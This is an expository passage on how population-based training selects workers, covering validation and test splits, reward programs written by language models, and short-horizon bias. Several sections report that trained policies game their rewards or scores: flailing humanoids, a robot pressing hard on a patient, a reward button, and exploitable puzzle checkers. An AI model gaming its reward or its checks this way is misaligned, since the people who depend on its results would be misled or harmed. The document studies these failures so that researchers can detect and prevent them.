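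The best worker in the population beat the best independent run in every task. In three tasks, only population-based training achieved nontrivial performance. On the one-armed version of the reorientation task, none of the eight independent runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. On the two-armed version, where the robot must pass the block between its hands, the best worker averaged nearly 40 successes out of a possible 50.

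Larger populations did better still. With 32 workers on the one-armed task, the best worker passed 42 successes. Each worker also trained for twice as many steps, so the experiment used eight times as much experience as the run with eight workers. The best worker had found an unusual method for difficult rotations. It put the block back on the table, turned it and picked it up again. This is slower but reduces the risk of a drop, so it suits a metric that counts consecutive successes and mostly ignores speed. A designer who needed a fast robot would have wanted a different metric.

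The whole system works much better than independent runs, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the combined metric, because every population used that metric for selection.

### Rewards written by language models

In football and DexPBT, selection could adjust only the weights of reward terms that people had written. In more recent work, a language model writes the reward function as a short program. It proposes several programs, a learning algorithm trains a policy with each, and a separate task score determines which program survives. The model then revises the survivor or combines it with others. Most of these systems train each policy from scratch, so they pass on rewards but not learned behaviour.

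In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three roles: inventing new kinds of reward, cautiously improving the best one, and combining good ones. The system tested 80 rewards per task and selected them using a score that the learning algorithm did not receive, such as forward speed or success rate. It averaged 2.49 across six robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is the result from a bare success signal and 1 is the result from the benchmark's human-written reward. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the same kind of search as a tree, came second with 2.15.

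One task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of that average. The human-written reward worked so badly there that the new reward scored 8.1 on this scale. Over the other five tasks, the new method averages about 1.36 and the tree search about 1.26. The same score was used for selection and for reporting these results, so readers cannot tell from the comparison whether the policies had exploited it.

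*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a larger study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, did look for this. It compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with nearly all the methods limited to 40 trained policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward programs side by side, did best overall. Most differences between the other methods were too small to be certain.

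The researchers also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of these concern selection. The first was to compare rewards by task success. The second was to keep the checkpoint from each training run that had the highest return under that run's own reward. The second choice does not break the rule against comparing workers by different rewards, because all the checkpoints in a run share one reward function.

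The study makes a rare direct comparison of two selection metrics, using two versions of a new method that differed only in how they ranked rewards. One version ranked them by each benchmark's own reward or success signal, and gave the language model the resulting scores as feedback but not the benchmark's reward function. The other used a model that can interpret images to judge from video frames how well the robot had completed the task. Over all 21 tasks, the version with the benchmark signal came first and the version with the visual judge second, ahead of all six published methods. The final scores also came from the benchmarks, which gives the first version an advantage, but the second version's result shows that a search can do well without access to the benchmark's score.

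Over five rounds of selection on one group of ten tasks, the written rewards became slightly less similar to the benchmark's own reward, and this similarity had almost no relation to how well the policy scored. A useful training reward need not resemble the metric used to select it, as the conceding penalty in football also shows.

### Whether the task score was gamed

On some tasks, a policy could earn a high reward without moving naturally. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Sixty-seven of the clips showed a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the policies in these clips earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, but they moved the humanoid forward by flailing its limbs, and the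 raters judged all nine unnatural.

The researchers then wrote simple controllers by hand to test what the benchmark would reward. One hopped while facing backwards and another rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the best trained policies. As with the cartwheeling cheetah, whether the flailing counts as failure depends on the intended skill, but rocking in place is not walking. The walking and crawling rewards are therefore gameable proxies, even though nobody trained on them directly.

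The most worrying case was a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. A separate score for the patient's preferences was low, but it played no part in selection.

The problem was more serious in some cases than in others. The table shows how closely the raters' judgment of completion agreed with the benchmark's score, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

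| Type of task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks with a robot arm | 0.78 |
| Standard movement tasks | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

Agreement can be low even when the benchmark is right. When a robot assists a patient, people often cannot see on video whether a tool is touching the skin or how hard it is pressing, and the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. With the humanoid, the raters were much stricter than the benchmark. The study is small and both raters were its authors, but the hand-written controllers show a flaw in the humanoid rewards without relying on ratings.

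Replacing the benchmark with a visual judge would not solve the problem by itself. The judge's ratings were close to the benchmark's scores for poor policies but much further off for good ones, which selection most needs to tell apart. *RDA* (2026), one of the six published methods in the comparison, ranks rewards by such a judge during the search. Its final evaluation reports a policy's success rate separately from how well its behaviour matches the instructions, which makes it possible to notice a policy that reaches the goal in an unwanted way. A visual judge also provides the second measure, but it is a different model from the one that writes the rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system in which a language model creates the task score. This saves human effort, but someone then has to check the generated score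 as carefully as a human-written one.

### A sound score and an exploitable reward

Selecting on task success can also go wrong when the score is sound. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for reward functions that help an agent explore small grid worlds with keys and locked doors. Each function rewarded four kinds of event: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search varied 12 numbers that set how much each event was rewarded and how soon it could be rewarded again. It selected reward functions by how often agents solved two training tasks, and Metoyer had published the whole plan before the search began.

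The best reward from an evolutionary search helped on a third task that the search had not used. Agents with this reward averaged a success rate of 0.46 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents that received only the task's own reward. A hand-designed reward that singled out the correct key and door did better, at 0.77.

The scores from the evolutionary search were too high. It tested 120 rewards, each with three random seeds per task. Its three best rewards scored 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68, but fell to 0.59, 0.60 and 0.50 when retested with ten new seeds. Three rewards from a purely random search had scored lower at first, but all three overtook them in the second test, so the initial ranking was wrong. Part of the drop probably comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. That does not explain why the randomly found rewards improved, and Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may also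 have differed in difficulty.

Metoyer then added a button to one of the training tasks. Under the searched reward, the agent has four "needs", each starting at 0.5, and is rewarded for reducing them. The total reward available at the start is the sum of the four weights multiplied by 0.5², which is 0.64. Normally the agent has to explore, pick things up and open doors to earn this. The button set all four needs to zero, so the agent earned the full amount by pressing it once at the start.

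Agents that trained with the button available had an average success rate of 0.14, compared with 0.83 without it and 0.29 for agents that had no exploration reward. The agents with the button still collected almost the maximum exploration reward, 0.637 per episode. The button gave them the reward without the behaviour it was meant to teach, although it did not prevent them from solving the task.

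The agents exploited the reward but not the selection metric, task success, which fell sharply when they did so. If the button had been present during the search, low task success would have counted against this reward and favoured one that agents could not exploit with the button. Metoyer therefore recommends that the environments used for selection include likely exploits and more varied tasks than two short sequences of keys and doors.

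## Selecting on fixed opponents and held-out tasks

Frozen opponents and held-out tasks give every worker the same test regardless of the rest of the population, so copying can't shift the scores the way it can shift Elo ratings. The designers first have to decide what to hold out.

### What to hold out

In a team game, designers can hold out opponents, teammates, maps or whole tasks. Each tests a different part of the skill.

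| Held out | What it tests | How a worker could do well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | beating strategies that the population lacks | by exploiting a weakness its usual opponents share |
| Teammates | cooperating with strangers | by relying on habits that only its usual partners know |
| Maps | finding its way in an unfamiliar layout | by memorising routes |
| Tasks | applying its abilities to a different goal | by repeating one routine that has always earned reward |

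Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The Capture the Flag agents coped with unseen maps and with the fetch test, yet two testers learned to beat them consistently on a single map. The choice should depend on how people will use the agent. If it will always play strangers on the same tournament map, its selection metric needs unfamiliar opponents much more than unfamiliar maps.

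In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) measured how varied training helps and hurts agents. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 computer-generated levels of four simple grid games, then tested them on 100 held-out levels. In these runs, each agent learned by playing with copies of itself.

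In all four games, scores on new levels rose with the number of training levels. At about 1,000 training levels, scores on new and familiar levels were nearly equal. If a game can easily generate many maps, the ordinary training score may be a fair measure of play on new maps, and designers could use their evaluation budget for opponents or tasks instead.

In some games, this variety made agents worse on familiar levels. The table shows Elo ratings from matches among the differently trained agents in a grid version of Capture the Flag.

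| Training levels | Elo on a training level | Elo on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On the training level, the agents trained on 100 levels lead those trained on 10,000 by 121 points, a predicted win rate of 67 percent. On new levels they trail by 121 points, a predicted win rate of 33 percent. An exploit step that compared these agents on the training level would therefore copy the ones that play worse on new levels.

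Performance also depended on the partner. In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup together, two agents trained on the same single level worked together fairly well on it, but results generally got worse when one of them was paired with a more broadly trained agent. Testing a worker only with copies of itself would miss this problem.

In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples, which regrow only if the players leave some unpicked nearby. The agents that earned the most had trained on one level and played in groups trained on 10,000, while those that earned the least had trained on 10,000 levels and played in groups trained on one. The narrowly trained agents probably picked greedily and benefited from the others' restraint. Selecting on individual reward in mixed groups would then favour the greedy agents, even though groups trained on many levels earned more on new levels. If the intended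 skill includes cooperation, the metric has to include the group's performance as well.

McKee and colleagues also trained populations of different sizes on single levels, and they describe no copying between agents. In larger populations, two randomly chosen agents were more likely to act differently in the same situation. This variety made agents stronger in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, where the Elo rating rose from 751 for an agent trained alone to 1123 in a population of eight and 1145 in one of sixteen. It had no measurable effect in HarvestPatch or in a traffic navigation game. These tests used the training levels, so they don't show whether varied partners also help on new maps.

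### When every worker beats the bots

Fixed opponents stop being useful for selection once every worker beats them. Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Sample Factory*, when they trained eight workers against the scripted bots of the first-person shooter Doom in duel and deathmatch modes. The bots had full access to the game state, while the workers saw only the screen and a few figures such as health and ammunition.

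The final agents won every match in both modes against bots at the highest difficulty. They averaged 34.7 kills to 3.6 in the duel and 80.5 to 12.6 in the deathmatch. Workers learned to win every match early in training, so win rate soon stopped distinguishing good workers from better ones.

This can happen before the win rate reaches 100 percent. Suppose one worker wins 99 percent of its matches against the bots and another wins 99.9 percent. The second is about 400 Elo points stronger against those bots, but if each plays 100 matches, there is a one-in-three chance that both win them all. The number of matches needed to detect a given Elo gap is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate, so a comparison at 99 percent needs about 25 times as many matches as one at 50 percent. Bots that nearly always win are equally uninformative, so the best fixed opponents for selection are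 ones that workers beat about half the time.

Petrenko and colleagues selected on the total number of kills instead, which could keep rising after the win rate had reached its limit. But by this metric, a worker that wins 40 to 30 outranks one that wins 20 to 2, although the second may well be harder to beat. The difference between a worker's kills and its opponent's would also keep rising, and it would rank the second worker first.

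In a separate run, eight workers played duels against one another and were selected only on their win rate. A worker received 1 for outscoring its opponent and 0 for a loss or a draw. The win rate can't saturate across such a population, because each win for one worker is a loss for another.

Petrenko and colleagues describe the copying rule for this run differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, a worker copies the best worker if its win rate is less than half of the best worker's. In the appendix, each worker in the bottom 30 percent copies a random worker from the top 30 percent if their win rates differ by at least 0.35. Both rules require a wide gap, so if they had applied either one to win rates against the bots, copying would have stopped once all the workers were winning nearly every match.

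Petrenko and colleagues then played 100 duels between the highest-scoring agents from the two populations. The self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. The best workers in the other agent's population beat the bots every time, so a perfect record against the bots was poor evidence of general skill at duels. The researchers conclude that the losing agent had overfitted to a single type of opponent.

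The training opponents changed along with the metric, so this result does not show that winning is a better selection metric than kills. An agent trained only against bots might have lost just as heavily if selection had used wins. To isolate the metric, one would train both populations against the same opponents and change only the score that decides which agents copy which. The comparison also used only one agent from each population.

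### Ranking workers over thousands of tasks

Selection becomes harder when the intended skill covers many tasks, because someone has to combine the scores. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind faced this problem when training agents in XLand, a 3D world that generates both its maps and its games. An XLand task combines a map, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see the opponent without being seen. The agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps.

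Stooke and colleagues compared all the workers on one shared validation set. They could not use training reward as the selection metric, because each worker trained on its own mixture of tasks. A filter rejected tasks that were too easy or too hard for that worker, and the explore step could change the filter's thresholds. A mutation that let in easier tasks could therefore have raised a worker's average reward.

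They had two objections to a plain average over that set. First, tasks differ greatly in how much reward is available. If the best possible return is 800 on one task and 20 on another, a small improvement on the first raises the average more than mastering the second. Second, an average can hide total failure on a minority of tasks. DeepMind's blog post on the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), adds that averaging treats all tasks as equally interesting, which may not be true of computer-generated tasks.

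Ranking workers by their worst task fails if even one task is impossible, because every worker scores zero on it and they all tie. XLand contained such tasks, including some that required the agent to make its opponent hold an object, which it can't do if the opponent won't cooperate.

Stooke and colleagues dealt with the differences in scale by dividing each result by the best one known:

normalised score = perf(π, g) / norm(g).

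Here perf(π, g) is the average return of policy π on goal g with the least favourable mixture of known co-players, and norm(g) is the highest such value that any mixture of known agents achieves. They then sorted each worker's normalised scores and took the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that a worker reaches or exceeds on 90 percent of tasks. Because the percentiles stop at the median, a worker gains nothing from scoring even higher on its best half of the tasks.

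One worker counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and better at one or more, which is called Pareto dominance. The following example uses three invented workers and the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

| Worker | Scores | 10th | 20th | 50th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 on a quarter of tasks, 1 on the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 on every task | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
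| C | 0.5 on a quarter of tasks, 0.7 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

A plain average ranks A first, so selection would copy a worker that fails completely on a quarter of the tasks. Under the dominance rule, B can replace C, but A can't replace B or C, and neither can replace A. The rule prevents a worker that excels on only some tasks from replacing one that is competent on more of them, but it leaves many pairs of workers unranked. Dominance becomes rarer as the rule includes more percentiles, since an unlucky result at a single percentile is enough to block a copy.

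In practice, selection used only those three percentiles in the last three of five generations of training. In the first two, it used participation, the share of tasks on which a worker earns any reward. Each generation also needed a single best agent to teach the next, but dominance may not identify one. Stooke and colleagues therefore chose the agent with the highest participation in the first two generations and the one with the highest 10th percentile after that.

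| Result on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

(The median can exceed 100 percent because the test set compares agents with a fixed group of older ones.)

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, so participation could reach at most about 95 percent. Participation was already at 91 percent after two generations, so it could hardly have guided selection any further, like the win rate against the Doom bots, while the 10th percentile still had a long way to rise.

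When Stooke and colleagues replaced population-based training with eight fixed settings, the best agent's 10th percentile fell by about 20 percent. Removing the filter on training tasks lowered it by about 65 percent. They did not try selecting on a plain average, so the case for percentiles rests on the reasoning above, not on a measured gain.

### Why selection needs a third set

A validation set is no longer held out once it is used for selection. The validation tasks provide no gradient, but their scores determine which weights are copied, so after many rounds the surviving weights are the ones that suited those tasks. Part of the top-scoring member's lead is also luck, especially when the set is small, and that part tends to disappear on new tasks, as some of the gain did in the 2017 translation experiment.

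Suppose a validation set contains ten frozen opponents, six of which leave their base undefended early in the match. Worker A, which has learned to rush the base, wins 90 percent of its matches against those six and 40 percent against the other four, for an average of 70 percent. Worker B wins 60 percent against all ten. Selection will therefore spread A's habit of rushing. If only one in ten opponents in the wider game leaves its base open, A will win 45 percent of its matches there, while B may still win 60 percent.

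The designers therefore need a third set that they don't use for selection. They use the training set to update the weights, the validation set to choose which workers to copy and which one to keep at the end, and the test set to measure the chosen worker after that choice. Reporting whichever worker does best on the test set would turn it into a second validation set.

A separate test set cannot expose a bias it shares with the validation set. If six of the ten test opponents also leave their base open, A will score 70 percent there as well. Test opponents from the same source can show whether a validation score came from luck or adaptation to particular opponents, but detecting that the opponents were unrepresentative requires a different source. XLand's designers kept the maps and games of the validation set at a minimum distance from those of the test set. Five of the seven test co-players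 also never appeared in validation. The designers wrote a further 42 tasks by hand, such as hide-and-seek, and used them for neither training nor selection.

### Three splits in language-model training

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the three-way split to language models. Eight workers start from the same model and train by reinforcement learning on the training split, whose tasks are scored automatically. Validation scores, compared at equal computing time, determine which workers copy others. The test split is used only for reporting.

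| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | What is new in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (logic puzzles) | 161,213 | 229 | 998 | puzzles, from the same 35 families |
| Nemotron (mathematics, science, programming and others) | 81,725 | 512 | 512 | questions, of the same six types |
| Gaia2 (personal-assistant tasks) | 458 | 153 | 189 | users' data, in the same applications |
| AppWorld (tasks solved by writing code) | 90 | 55 | 168 normal, 417 challenge | requests |

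In game terms, the first three benchmarks test new maps more than new tasks. A high score on Enigmata's test set shows that a model can solve new puzzles of the kinds it trained on, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve other kinds.

Xu and colleagues compared the population with eight independent runs that used the same computing resources and carefully tuned settings. The table gives test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training.

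| Test set | Independent runs, mean of 8 | Population, mean of 8 | Independent run with best validation score | Population worker with best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The population also finished ahead on Gaia2, and its mean was higher on every benchmark. But the last two columns are more relevant to someone who needs only one model. In those columns, the population's gain on Enigmata shrinks to 0.1 points, and the independent run scores about four points higher on AppWorld's challenge set.

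That last result shows that validation scores may not predict performance on different tasks. On AppWorld's normal test set, the worker with the population's highest validation score got 86.9, and the one with the lowest got 80.4. On the challenge set, they got 64.2 and 67.2, respectively. Noise may explain some of this, since validation used only 55 tasks. But if the challenge set is closer to the intended use, the designers should include similar tasks in validation.

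Further runs separate the effects of copying and mutation. On Enigmata, copying without mutation scored 77.7, as good as the full method, so selection accounts for the whole gain when the initial settings are good. From deliberately poor settings, the independent runs averaged 40.9, copying alone 70.1, and copying with mutation 76.4. On Nemotron, mutation without copying reached 52.2, compared with 60.6 for the full method.

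Mutation could also change a worker's evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words when it answers the validation and test questions but does not affect training. A worker could therefore raise its score without learning anything. Such a gain may be legitimate, since users could run the model at the same temperature and get the same better answers. But it is harder to credit the population's gain to training, because the independent runs kept their temperature fixed. When Xu and colleagues fixed it for the population too, the mean on Nemotron was 58.6, so most of the 11-point gain did not come from changing the evaluation temperature.

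Splitting the data doesn't protect against a faulty scoring program that all three splits share. Before their main experiments, Xu and colleagues found several such faults in Enigmata. About half of the boards in one sliding-tile puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the marks by always answering "no solution". In two arithmetic games, the checker accepted operations that the rules forbid. Selecting on validation scores would have favored models that exploited these faults, and their test scores would have risen too. In the crossword family, 84.8 percent of the clue-and-answer pairs in the evaluation sets also appeared word for word in training, so those puzzles were hardly held out. Xu and colleagues removed the crosswords and repaired the other puzzles.

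One of their comparisons also shows how easily a test set becomes part of selection. To study larger populations, they report the highest test score any worker reached in any single evaluation. For the eight-worker Enigmata population, that score was 79.4 percent, while the worker with the best validation score averaged 78.1. The first figure overstates what a designer could expect, because finding that worker requires looking at the test results. With 16 workers the highest score was 81.0, but a larger population also has more chances to produce a high score by luck.

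### The cost of evaluation and when to refresh

Held-out evaluation uses computing time that could go to training. On Enigmata, each validation round takes two answers to each of 229 puzzles, or 458 answers, which is more than the initial target of 320 for a training step. The workers ran these evaluations on the same processors that trained them, which slowed training. A typical worker ran the validation set after every second training step, or about every 0.4 hours. On Gaia2, where each task can take up to 200 steps, the interval was about 1.1 hours.

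Evaluation can be much faster in games. By its fifth generation, XLand's validation set combined 2,900 pairs of maps and games with six co-players, making 17,400 tasks. Running one episode of every task takes about 16 million steps in total. An XLand agent trained at about 50,000 steps per second, so a full round at that speed would take about five minutes, which is practical if comparisons are hours apart.

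Test-set evaluation is the easiest to cut back, since selection doesn't need it. Xu and colleagues evaluated on the test set throughout training to draw learning curves, and each evaluation on Enigmata took 998 answers. A single evaluation at the end is enough for a final score, and it also removes the temptation to act on test results during training.

A validation set becomes less useful with repeated use. At one round every 0.4 hours, a worker attempts the same 229 puzzles about 165 times in a 66-hour run. A designer may need to replace the set because scores saturate or because workers overfit to it. Saturation shows up in the scores, as with the Doom bots, but overfitting doesn't, because the validation score keeps rising. A designer can check for overfitting by occasionally scoring the workers on fresh validation tasks to see whether their scores and ranking hold. Using the test set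 for this check would gradually make it less reliable too.

How much work refreshing the tasks takes depends on where they come from. A program can generate new maps or logic puzzles with very little effort, so there is little reason to keep the same ones for a whole run. AppWorld has only 55 usable validation tasks, and creating more would take human work.

XLand's designers refreshed part of their validation set once per generation, which lasted days. They kept the maps and games but added the best agent from the previous generation as a new co-player and recalculated the normalising scores. The earlier co-players stayed, so a worker could not rank higher by beating the newest opponent while forgetting how to handle the old ones. The test set never changed, so its scores can show progress from one generation to the next.

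Changing the set in the middle of a run is riskier, because old and new scores are no longer comparable. In Xu and colleagues' system, a weak worker can copy an older checkpoint whose recorded score matches or beats the current best. If the designers switched to harder puzzles, checkpoints scored on the easier ones would look better than every current worker, and selection would undo recent progress. After the set changes, the system should therefore rescore every worker and stored checkpoint before copying again.

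## Comparing workers partway through training

Designers usually want the best agent at the end of the run, but even a metric that measures exactly the intended skill measures it only at the moment of comparison. Some settings raise the score now but reduce later progress, and selection favours them. The best-known example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

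### Two workers and a learning rate

With a high learning rate, a network moves quickly towards a good solution but can't settle there, because the noise in each update pushes it away. Lowering the rate removes most of this noise at once but also slows all later progress.

Suppose a worker's score is 100 minus its distance from the best solution, minus a penalty for noise. At the high learning rate, the noise penalty is 15 points and the distance shrinks by 20 percent every million steps. At the low rate, the penalty is 1 point and the distance shrinks by 2 percent. Workers A and B both start at a distance of 50. Worker A lowers its rate immediately, while worker B waits until the last million steps.

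| Million steps | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 68.6 |
| 9 | 57.3 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 92.4 |

If selection compares A and B after 1 million steps, B copies A's weights and low rate, and the population finishes at about 58 instead of 92. Mutation is unlikely to undo the mistake, because a worker that raised its rate again would immediately lose 14 points to noise and regain only about 10 by the next comparison.

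Longer intervals between comparisons reduce the loss. Suppose that after each comparison one worker lowers its rate and another keeps the high rate. With comparisons every 2 million steps, B survives the first, but a worker that then lowers its rate wins the second by 68 to 65, and the population finishes at 72. With comparisons every 5 million steps, the population finishes at 84, but selection happens only twice in the whole run.

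*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analyses this trade-off in a mathematical model of training. The model treats the loss as a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the steep sides, but it also carries them along the shallow floor. Choosing the best rate for the next step alone is optimal if there is no noise, or if the bowl and the noise are the same in every direction. Otherwise, this method lowers the rate far too early. In the paper's neural-network experiments, automatic tuners with a 100-step horizon set rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. Those tuners used gradients instead of selection, and population-based training usually has a much longer horizon, so the bias towards low rates may be smaller there.

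A better search for new settings can make the problem worse. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five versions of population-based training, three of which replace random mutation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict which settings will work. The theory behind those three treats the final score as the sum of the gains between comparisons, so maximising each gain should maximise the total. But each gain depends on the weights produced by earlier choices. In the example above, A gains 15 points in the first million steps and B gains 10, but over the next nine million A gains 8 and B gains 47.

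Chebykin's (2026) dissertation, *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, compares four methods for tuning the learning rate of an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The leading method changed during training. One Bayesian version led after about 5,000 training steps and another after about 10,000. Ordinary population-based training, which lowered the learning rate more gradually, later overtook both. The eventual winner had started as the worst of the four.

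### Selecting on the rate of improvement

That winner was FIRE PBT, which Dalibard and Jaderberg designed to reduce short-sighted selection (*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, 2021). They assume that if two networks have similar scores and train with similar hyperparameters, the one that improves faster will finish with the higher score.

The method arranges the workers in a chain of sub-populations. The final sub-population selects on the ordinary score, so it tends to settle on low learning rates. The others, called parents, select on improvement. Extra workers called evaluators measure that improvement as follows:

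1. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent worker and the hyperparameters of the best worker in the next sub-population along the chain.
2. It trains with this combination and records its score at regular intervals, which produces a curve.
3. The system compares the curve with those of other workers in the same parent sub-population. It smooths each pair of curves to find where the lower one first reaches the other's starting score. From there it takes an equal number of steps from each and subtracts one curve's best score from the other's.
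4. The sum of these differences is the parent worker's selection metric. Within each sub-population, low scorers copy high scorers as usual.
5. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the worker whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that worker copies the evaluator's weights.

Suppose one evaluator records scores of 60, 65, 70, 72 and 74, and another records 70, 73 and 76. The first gains an average of 3.5 points per interval and the second gains 3. But progress usually slows as scores rise, so this average favours the curve that started lower. From a score of 70, the first reaches 74 in two intervals and the second reaches 76, so the second is 2 points ahead.

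When one curve lies entirely above the other, the method shifts the higher curve down by various amounts and gives it credit only if it also improves faster from a shared level. This step assumes that progress under fixed settings slows steadily, which may not hold for an agent that suddenly discovers a new skill.

In the two-worker example, an evaluator could take B's weights after 1 million steps and train them at A's low rate. After another million steps, they would score 59.8, compared with 51.0 for A. This would reveal progress that noise had hidden, and A would then copy B's weights.

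Dalibard and Jaderberg tested the method on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, tuning only the learning rate. They then trained networks from scratch with the schedules each method had found.

| Method | Workers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary population-based training | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned schedule, random starting scale | 50 | 76.6% |

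The new networks inherited no weights, so the gap of nearly five points comes from the schedules. The last row also shows that a designer who already knows a good schedule may not need the method.

Dalibard and Jaderberg also report that FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final returns than ordinary population-based training on two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid. In Chebykin's tests, FIRE PBT did best on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 22 or 50 workers, but it generally did poorly on the simulated robots Hopper and Humanoid. Dalibard and Jaderberg trained for 6 billion steps and Chebykin for 150 million, so favouring long-term improvement had less time to help in the later test. The two studies also used different learning algorithms. FIRE PBT needed about ten times as many evaluations as the other methods, which noticeably slowed the robot experiments.

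### Selecting at several intervals at once

Multiple-Frequencies PBT avoids predicting long-term performance by letting some workers train for longer before comparing them. Doulazmi and colleagues divided 32 workers into four groups of eight, which carried out selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. Selection could change the learning rate and the entropy cost, and lowering either one can raise the score quickly.

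At each selection, the top half of a group continues unchanged and the bottom quarter becomes mutated copies of the top quarter. The remaining quarter can copy better agents from other groups. What they copy depends on the other group's interval:

- From a group with a longer interval, an agent takes both weights and hyperparameters. The better score suggests that its own group has been too short-sighted.
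- From a group with a shorter interval, it takes only the weights and combines them with the hyperparameters of the best agent in its own group. This keeps a prematurely low learning rate from spreading to the more patient groups.

Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. The table gives the best agent's score, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. Ordinary population-based training selected every 1 million steps.

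| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary, 50 million | Multiple intervals, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | Ordinary, 1 billion | Multiple intervals, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
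| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, ordinary population-based training led random search at 50 million steps but gained only 48 points over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. By a billion steps, ordinary population-based training trailed random search on every robot except Hopper. The simulator's default for most of these tasks is 50 million steps, which is too short to show this problem.

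The experiment described at the start showed that frequent copying can hurt even when the learning rate and all other hyperparameters are fixed, because it fills the population with similar agents. Humanoid agents, for example, can get stuck running on one leg. Their scores must drop before they can learn a better gait, and a short copying interval leaves little time for the scores to recover.

Doulazmi and colleagues also ran all 32 agents at each of the four intervals separately. Most of the longer intervals beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Combining the intervals matched or beat each single interval by the end of training and usually reached high scores sooner. Designers who know which interval to use can therefore get much of the final gain from ordinary population-based training with a longer interval.

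### What counts as the same moment

Workers can also be at different points in training when selection compares them, because some settings make each update slower and some machines start late or stop for a while. There are three common rules for choosing which scores to compare. The latest-checkpoint rule, which the original asynchronous method uses, compares each worker's newest score. The equal-steps rule, used in DexPBT, compares scores recorded after the same number of environment steps. The equal-compute rule, which Xu and colleagues use for language models, compares scores after the same amount of computing.

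The following three hypothetical workers use identical machines and each improve at a constant rate. Worker C has run for twice as long as the others. Worker D learns from each batch of experience many times, so it improves more per step but takes fewer steps per hour. Worker E uses each batch once.

| Worker | Hours run | Steps per hour | Latest score | Score at 2.5 million steps | Score at 5 hours |
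|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 1 million | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 million | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 5 | 2 million | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The latest-checkpoint rule ranks C first, although C learns the slowest per hour. The rule favors workers that have used more compute, so a good worker can lose its weights merely because its machine started late. The rule is reasonable if the designers only want the strongest network available now, but it gives little information about which settings are better.

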